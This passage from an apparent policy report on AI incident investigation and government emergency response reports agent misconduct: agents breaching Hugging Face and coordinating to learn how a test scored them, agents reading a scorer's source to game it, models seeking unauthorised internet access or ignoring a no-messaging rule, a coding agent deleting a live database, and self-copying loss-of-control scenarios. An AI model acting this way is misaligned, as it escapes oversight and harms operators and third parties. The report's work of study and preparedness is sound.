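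Trade secrets are a more serious problem, since the cause of an incident may lie in how a company trains its models. But aircraft makers have secrets too, and the NTSB still examines their designs. Someone investigating an AI incident could see everything, let the company ask for particular passages to stay private, and then decide whether to agree.

Criminals could also exploit a detailed report or a central store of transcripts. Investigators could examine the records on the developer's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did, and publish the causes first and the technical details only after repairs. Greene adds that a review should not start while responders are still fighting an intrusion. For AI, it would be sensible to preserve the records at once and hold interviews later.

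Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board would have five Senate-confirmed members, could subpoena witnesses, and would examine near misses as well as hacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Like the NTSB, it would not assign legal fault.

The bill has two problems. First, it focuses on hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is not clearly either. The board might have to treat that breach as a weakness in the AI supply chain, which the bill also covers. Second, the board would coordinate with the Commerce Secretary, whose department already contains the testing centre and would house the regulator under the main frontier AI bills. If those bills pass, the board may need the kind of separation that Congress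 gave the NTSB in 1974. In November a bipartisan group proposed its own cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

### How lessons reach other developers

An investigation helps other companies only if they can find the result and recognise their own problem in it. For software flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has made this easier since 1999. It gives each publicly known flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the first flaw the Cyber Safety Review Board studied. A software maker, a security scanner and a hospital can then all identify the flaw by the same number.

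The system is cheap and useful, but for years it has depended on one funder. CISA pays MITRE, a nonprofit, to run it. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and some members of the programme's board announced a foundation to find other funding. An AI equivalent should have several funders from the start.

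CVE numbers already cover the software flaws in an AI incident, but no equivalent exists for the agents' behaviour. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI told a software maker about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited, which the maker could then repair for everyone. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. A shared record of this behaviour would help a developer see that a strange event was not a one-off. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such information privately, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

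The public collections work mainly from published reports. People send news stories and other accounts to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group the stories about each event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a monitor that finds and groups news stories automatically. Both are good for discovering what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't show how often agents fail. They also couldn't have listed the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted until Anthropic disclosed them.

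News reports also contain mistakes. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared 253 records of AI agent incidents with the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 (30%), usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Two records conflicted with their sources. In one, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

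The choice of source also affects which danger looks most important. Among 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Among the 72 incidents that caused real harm, only two involved prompt injection, and 62 involved no attacker. A company that followed only the security research would focus on prompt injection and neglect the failures that occur without an attacker.

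### Turning an incident into a test

Wang and colleagues also turned 96 of the incidents into tests. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Wang and colleagues built an offline copy of that setup and a second copy that differed only in having a separate temporary database for tests, then ran current models on both.

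The effect of the blamed cause is the difference between two rates:

effect = harm rate with the cause − harm rate without it

The models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs without it, which supports the report's explanation. In a similar reconstruction of the Medicare portal breach, agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs and in none of the 30 control runs.

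Across all 108 reconstructions, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. Wang and colleagues report reproducing 89% of the incidents' harms, but that figure includes results from older, weaker models and from reconstructions they revised after a failed first attempt. In the main runs, the current models caused harm in 57 of the 108 reconstructions (53%).

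Developers can also use the tests to look for fixes. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. Running all the tests on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so developers could easily do it before every release. They would have to watch for contamination, because the tests are public.

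Wang and colleagues reproduced only the first step of the Hugging Face breach, when agents begin to coordinate. They put 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 on a closed network and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish without a missing key. Of those 35 agents, 11 posted requests for help when a configuration file listed a shared message board, and none did when the file listed something else. If the listing made no difference, a result this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

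That calculation treats the agents as independent, but all 35 read one another's posts, so the first few may have prompted the rest. Repeating the whole experiment several times would give better evidence. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though a rule forbade messaging. That run's prompt included a sentence about scoring that is not in the incident reports, so the two posting rates are not directly comparable. Still, the rule didn't stop most of the agents, and Wang and colleagues advise builders of test environments to leave out shared services altogether.

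In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) divided the breach into four steps, from misusing shared storage to reaching an outside system, and simulated each one offline. They ran publicly available models 64 times on each step. In the first step, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried unauthorised ways to reach the internet in every run. Reservations about hacking appeared in only two runs, and the model went ahead in both, while concerns about the dishonesty of making up data appeared in 47.

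The second step, asking other agents for help, was rare in these tests. It became much more common when Slocum and colleagues told the model in an added line that it had been trained to collaborate. This fits an OpenAI researcher's statement to Wijk and colleagues that the real agents had received some training of this kind. The agents in Wang's experiment may have asked more readily because their configuration file pointed them to a message board, while Slocum's had to notice traces of other agents on their own. Slocum and colleagues also simulated the other agents instead of running them, and had to guess what messages the real ones had left.

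In the second test, some agents examined the scorer, as OpenAI's agents did. They obtained the test's source code, read how it scored them and changed their behaviour to suit, so Slocum and colleagues excluded those runs from the results.

Slocum and colleagues then gave an AI auditor only a general description of each behaviour and had it invent situations that might produce it. The auditor succeeded for all four steps, but rare behaviours take many attempts. If each attempt has a chance *q* of success, a tester needs about 1.6/*q* attempts for an 80% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, or about 160 attempts when *q* is 1%. Letting the auditor learn from earlier attempts cut the computing needed for the hardest step by a factor of 2.2. The auditor still needed a description of each behaviour, which Slocum and colleagues could provide only because OpenAI had publicly explained what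 its agents did.

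## Government emergency plans and exercises

A national emergency plan sets out in advance how officials will grade an event, who declares an emergency, which agency leads, what that agency may order and who speaks for the government. While harm from an AI agent is still spreading, someone may have to decide whether to disconnect a power company's network and what to tell the public. The developer can shut down its own agent, and an investigator can later work out why it misbehaved, but neither can make those decisions.

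### The American plan for cyberattacks

The United States has had an emergency plan for cyberattacks since 2016. President Obama's directive PPD-41 assigned the agencies' roles that July, and the National Cyber Incident Response Plan added the details in December. Officials grade each incident from 0 to 5, mainly by its likely effect on public health and safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence.

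| Level | Name | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None of consequence, or nobody has confirmed the event |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect these interests |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to affect them demonstrably |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to affect them significantly |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the government's stability or American lives |

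An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant", and the National Security Council can then set up a joint body called a Unified Coordination Group. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, CISA the assistance to victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the intelligence work. The group makes sure that the agencies give the public one consistent account. After the SolarWinds hack in December 2020, the three agencies announced such a group three days after CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the software.

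The plan gives no agency new legal powers, so CISA still can't make a private company disconnect a product. Under a 2021 law, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident for up to 120 days, but a declaration mainly releases money and coordinates help.

An AI agent that breaks into a company fits this plan fairly well, because the victim sees an ordinary intrusion. Grading the incident is harder, because the grade also depends on what the attacker seems to intend, from defacing a website to causing physical damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to learn how a test would score them, which no responder was likely to guess. Responders going by the visible damage would probably have rated the breach a 1 or a 2. That grade would not have reflected that hundreds of agents were taking part and that their developer had not noticed.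 A scale for AI incidents should therefore also include whether anyone can stop the agent and how many more systems it can reach.

PPD-41's division of work also needs changing. Pursuing an attacker makes little sense when the attack came from a company's own test and the most useful evidence is in that company's logs. The directive is older than the testing centre at NIST and gives it no role, although the centre's staff know the developers and their models better than most FBI agents do.

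### Four proposals for AI

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test case in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom would it consult, and what legal power would it use to stop the model? Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 would lead to quite different responses on the first day.

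RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The report considers this plausible because of warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. It found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which signs to look for.

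In the test case, the developer would do most of the first day's work, using an escalation procedure it had already practised. If the government had made reporting mandatory, it would hear about the copy and alert other departments and countries. If it also tracked large computing resources, as Somani and colleagues recommend, it might help find the servers. The report is more useful for identifying what is missing than for deciding what an official should do. The breaches of 2026 later supported its point about escalation, since OpenAI's staff had seen warnings that did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response.

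Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a much larger role for the government. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The developer might claim that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident. If such a person used the model to break into a company's systems, the developer would have to report the break-in even if it caused no damage.

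Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would have at most 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify a government agency, which could then coordinate emergency containment. The agency could later examine the model and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. Ortega supports each step with a similar practice that American regulators already use in nuclear power, aviation or research on dangerous organisms, then works through a hypothetical phishing attack. These precedents show that such powers are workable in the United States, but not that they would work on software that can spread in minutes.

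The definition of an incident is the best part of the proposal, because it covers near misses without listing them all in advance. But the developer writes the claims, so few events would count as incidents if the case were vague. A regulator would have to reject vague cases before release. The proposal also covers only public models, which excludes the unreleased model in the test case and the internal model that drove the Hugging Face breach. Ortega accepts, however, that developers could write such cases for internal models too.

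### Planning for functions

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues collect very different scenarios and ask which government capabilities would help in many of them, rather than trying to predict the emergency. The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. In each class they vary three yes-or-no features. For loss of control, these are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. The three features give eight combinations per class, so planners have to consider cases they would otherwise overlook.

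A capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For each scenario, raters first decide whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. One way to rank capabilities is by a "no-regret" share:

no-regret share = scenarios where it applies, effectiveness ≥ 2 and side effects ≤ 2, divided by all scenarios

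In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that governments would generally need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most methods. But mobilising institutions was rated decisive in only about one of the 28 scenarios (4%), compared with about nine (32%) for containing a deployment. Coordination would therefore help in most emergencies but would seldom end one without a way to stop the model.

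In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, and the chances were independent, the chance that all 12 would work would be only 28%. A government that had prepared six of them might have gained very little.

Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat these rankings as tentative, since they did the rating themselves. A full exercise would need judgements on 1,820 capability-scenario pairs, preferably from several experts each. The method also has no criteria for when to act. The paper's practical advice is more convincing than its numbers. A government should take two inexpensive steps, choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts at developers, suppliers and foreign regulators a response would rely on.

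The fourth proposal, from March 2026, is the registry of if-then plans that Mengesha designed alone. A public authority would publish scenarios, and companies and agencies would file plans describing what would trigger their response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. In the test case, a cloud company might have promised to suspend the account within an hour of a verified warning. The authority would look for gaps, such as a developer expecting the cloud company to act while the cloud company waits for a court order.

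Companies may file promises they don't intend to keep. Mengesha suggests making them post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they did nothing, and giving companies with better plans an advantage in public contracts. Nobody has yet tried the registry with AI companies, and the argument for it comes from economics and from experience in other fields.

| Proposal | The government's first day | What is missing |
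|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Receives the developer's report, alerts other agencies and countries | A threshold for an emergency response |
| Ortega | Receives notice within 24 hours, coordinates containment | Models still in internal use |
| Mengesha and colleagues | A lead agency uses staff and powers prepared in advance | A rule for when to act |
| Mengesha | Checks which filed plans apply and who has acted | Proof that companies would keep their promises |

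The proposals address different gaps, so a government could usefully combine them. It could begin its response when a safety claim fails and put a lead agency, chosen in advance, in charge. That agency would use the filed plans to identify which companies to call.

### What exercises have tested

CISA ran the first federal exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies talked through an attack on an AI system. The company Scale AI hosted a second exercise in San Francisco that September, in which about 150 people took part in a scenario set in the financial sector.

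The two exercises led to CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. It gives companies checklists of what to share about an attack or a weakness, and explains what CISA will do with the information. The playbook is voluntary and relies partly on the legal protections of the 2015 information-sharing law, which has since lapsed more than once. It would have helped Hugging Face more than OpenAI, because it mainly covers attacks on AI systems. Neither exercise centered on a developer discovering that its own agents were the intruders.

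RAND has since run exercises in which players take the roles of senior American officials after a large AI-enabled cyberattack. The players' responses depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Responsibility can be hard to establish in a real incident. It took nine days for anyone to connect the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's agents.

Exercises reveal wrong assumptions before anybody is hurt. Many of the assumptions worth testing for AI are mundane. An organiser could send a developer the name of an anonymous intruder's server on a Saturday night and time how long the company takes to recognise it, or ask an agency to reach the on-call engineer at each frontier developer. These tests would cost almost nothing and would have found weaknesses that mattered in July 2026.

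Health agencies already run emergency exercises across borders. In April 2026, the World Health Organization's Polaris II exercise tested how countries share information and mobilise staff in an outbreak, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

### China's emergency system

China has added AI to the general emergency system it has been building since the early 2000s. Zhang and colleagues report that the country's February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that call for "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting that China needed early warning and emergency response for AI.

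Chinese emergency law divides the work into four phases:

- prevention and preparedness;
- monitoring and early warning;
- response and rescue;
- recovery and reconstruction.

A national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They are for companies that provide AI services, which are supposed to prepare, respond and then assess their own performance.

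This gives China an advantage over the United States, because AI is part of a system with known procedures and established lines of authority, but listing AI in that system does not mean anyone has rehearsed a response. Zhang and colleagues consider the measures for preventing catastrophes underdeveloped, and note that most Chinese AI rules address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want developers to commit in advance to stricter safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Such commitments would strengthen the first two phases but do little for the third, when somebody has to stop a model that is already doing harm.

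### How ready are other countries?

The November 2026 survey by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference is the broadest attempt to compare countries' preparations. Researchers, mostly at Chinese institutions, examined public documents from 24 countries, including China, the United States, Britain, India and Brazil. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to grade it on 22 subjects, from S (the best) through A, B and C to D. An S or A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements". The survey includes no overall scores or ranking.

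| Subject | Countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Sharing warnings and exercising across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About one-quarter |

About 16 of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for spotting a danger, but only about ten have them for responding to it. That gap is plausible, because an existing cybersecurity agency can publish warnings about AI without much new authority, while responding requires several agencies to agree on who is in charge.

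The criteria make the grades for emergency response less informative than they look. To get an A, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI, evidence of coordination, review or recovery, and either an exercise or a real incident that it handled. To get an S, it needs to have handled a real incident and reviewed it or made improvements, but it does not need to have held an exercise. A country with an excellent, well-rehearsed plan but no incidents could therefore rank below one that handled a minor incident clumsily and then reviewed it.

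The researchers also counted only what they could find in public, up to 31 August 2026. World Internet Conference warns that missing evidence doesn't prove that a country has no plan, and some governments keep theirs secret. But foreign officials and private companies can't follow a plan they have never seen, so its absence from the survey is still some evidence that it would work poorly across borders.

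### Alerts and agreements across borders

An AI agent can start in one country, run on servers in a second and damage systems in a third. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, promising "rapid alert systems" for serious threats. Developers also agreed to build ways to shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

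The text is much weaker on how alerts would be shared. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents consistently, sharing timely information about them and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they don't promise to create one. The text has no contact list, deadline or common severity scale. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking means of enforcement.

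The membership is also incomplete. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's version, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Japan's Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, which probably explains the additions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert about one of Google's agents would therefore depend on other agreements or on the company's goodwill.

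Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a broader framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), described the request more modestly, as a call to begin discussions, and noted that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing for it. The day after the summit, he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for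 AI* (2026).

Because a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, Chatham House recommends drafting agreements now and keeping them ready for a crisis that makes governments willing to sign. Its precedent is a plan to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had a full draft ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A similar AI draft would need agreed core obligations, optional parts that governments could adapt to the crisis, and existing bodies to enforce it.

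The precedent is encouraging but not a close match for an AI emergency. Negotiators knew which gases they were dealing with and could wait years for political support. In an AI emergency, governments might have days, and would first have to agree on what had happened. Chatham House accepts that large diplomatic meetings are too slow for this, and suggests direct lines between senior officials, like the one set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. It also proposes expanding the international network of AI testing institutes so that it could host teams of experts who respond together.

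That network is a promising place to start because the United States already belongs to it. China does not, and is helping to build the separate World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to the World Internet Conference. The two groups could exchange their duty officers' phone numbers within a week, even though agreeing on shared rules may take years.

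### Is this all guesswork?

Nobody knows what a serious AI emergency will look like, and governments have prepared for the wrong emergency before. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out that when a pandemic came, the plans had not allowed for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The American list of emergency capabilities drew on 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and it kept influencing planners long after the main threats had changed.

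These failures are a good argument against detailed plans for one scenario, but a weaker argument against preparing functions that many scenarios need. Suppose there are ten possible emergencies, each with an independent 5% chance of happening in the next decade. A plan that works for only one of them has a 5% chance of being useful, while a capability that helps in eight has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The capability is worth building even if it is somewhat less effective in each case than a specialised plan.

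Planners still have to guess which capabilities are in the second group. The pilot ratings are too few to settle this, but the incidents of 2026 give some independent evidence. The Hugging Face breach, the UK AISI test and the false police tip had little in common technically, but each affected somebody outside the developer or tester who needed to hear from whoever had the logs. A staffed contact point and a rule about who informs the victims would have been useful each time. Governments can prepare both without a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

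Waiting for better forecasts also has consequences. Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks it considers likely to occur less than once in 100,000 years. These limits keep the list manageable, but they exclude the kind of danger that officials would have no experience handling.

### Keeping emergency powers limited

A government with the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency could use that power to punish a company it dislikes or cut off a service its critics depend on. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues include concentration of power as one of their four classes of crisis, and in some of those scenarios the actor who causes the crisis has legitimate authority to use the AI.

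Refusing to write a plan doesn't remove the danger, though. The Commerce Department didn't need an AI emergency law to impose the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

Chatham House recommends powers that start automatically under conditions defined in advance, and that courts and the public can scrutinise. These powers could include quickly demanding data from a company and temporarily restricting a system. Automatic triggers limit an official's discretion only if outsiders can check whether the condition has been met. A judge could verify that "an agent has entered a hospital's network and its operator can't stop it", but whether "a model threatens national security" would be left almost entirely to the official's judgement.

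How emergency powers end matters as much as how they begin. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote. Under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can then make new ones. The British model is better for AI because those who want to keep emergency powers should need someone else's approval.

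Planners can also favor tools that are hard to abuse. In the capability ratings, a government worried about misuse can count only measures with the lowest score for side effects. These measures take state money and effort but put nobody else at risk. A staffed hotline easily qualifies, but an order to cut off a company's computing power probably doesn't, so such an order should require a second signature and a quick hearing.

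The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect long before most of its other measures, so the government could act against a model before the ordinary standards for judging it were in force. A short time limit on each emergency order, which only a court or Congress could extend, would make the early start much safer.
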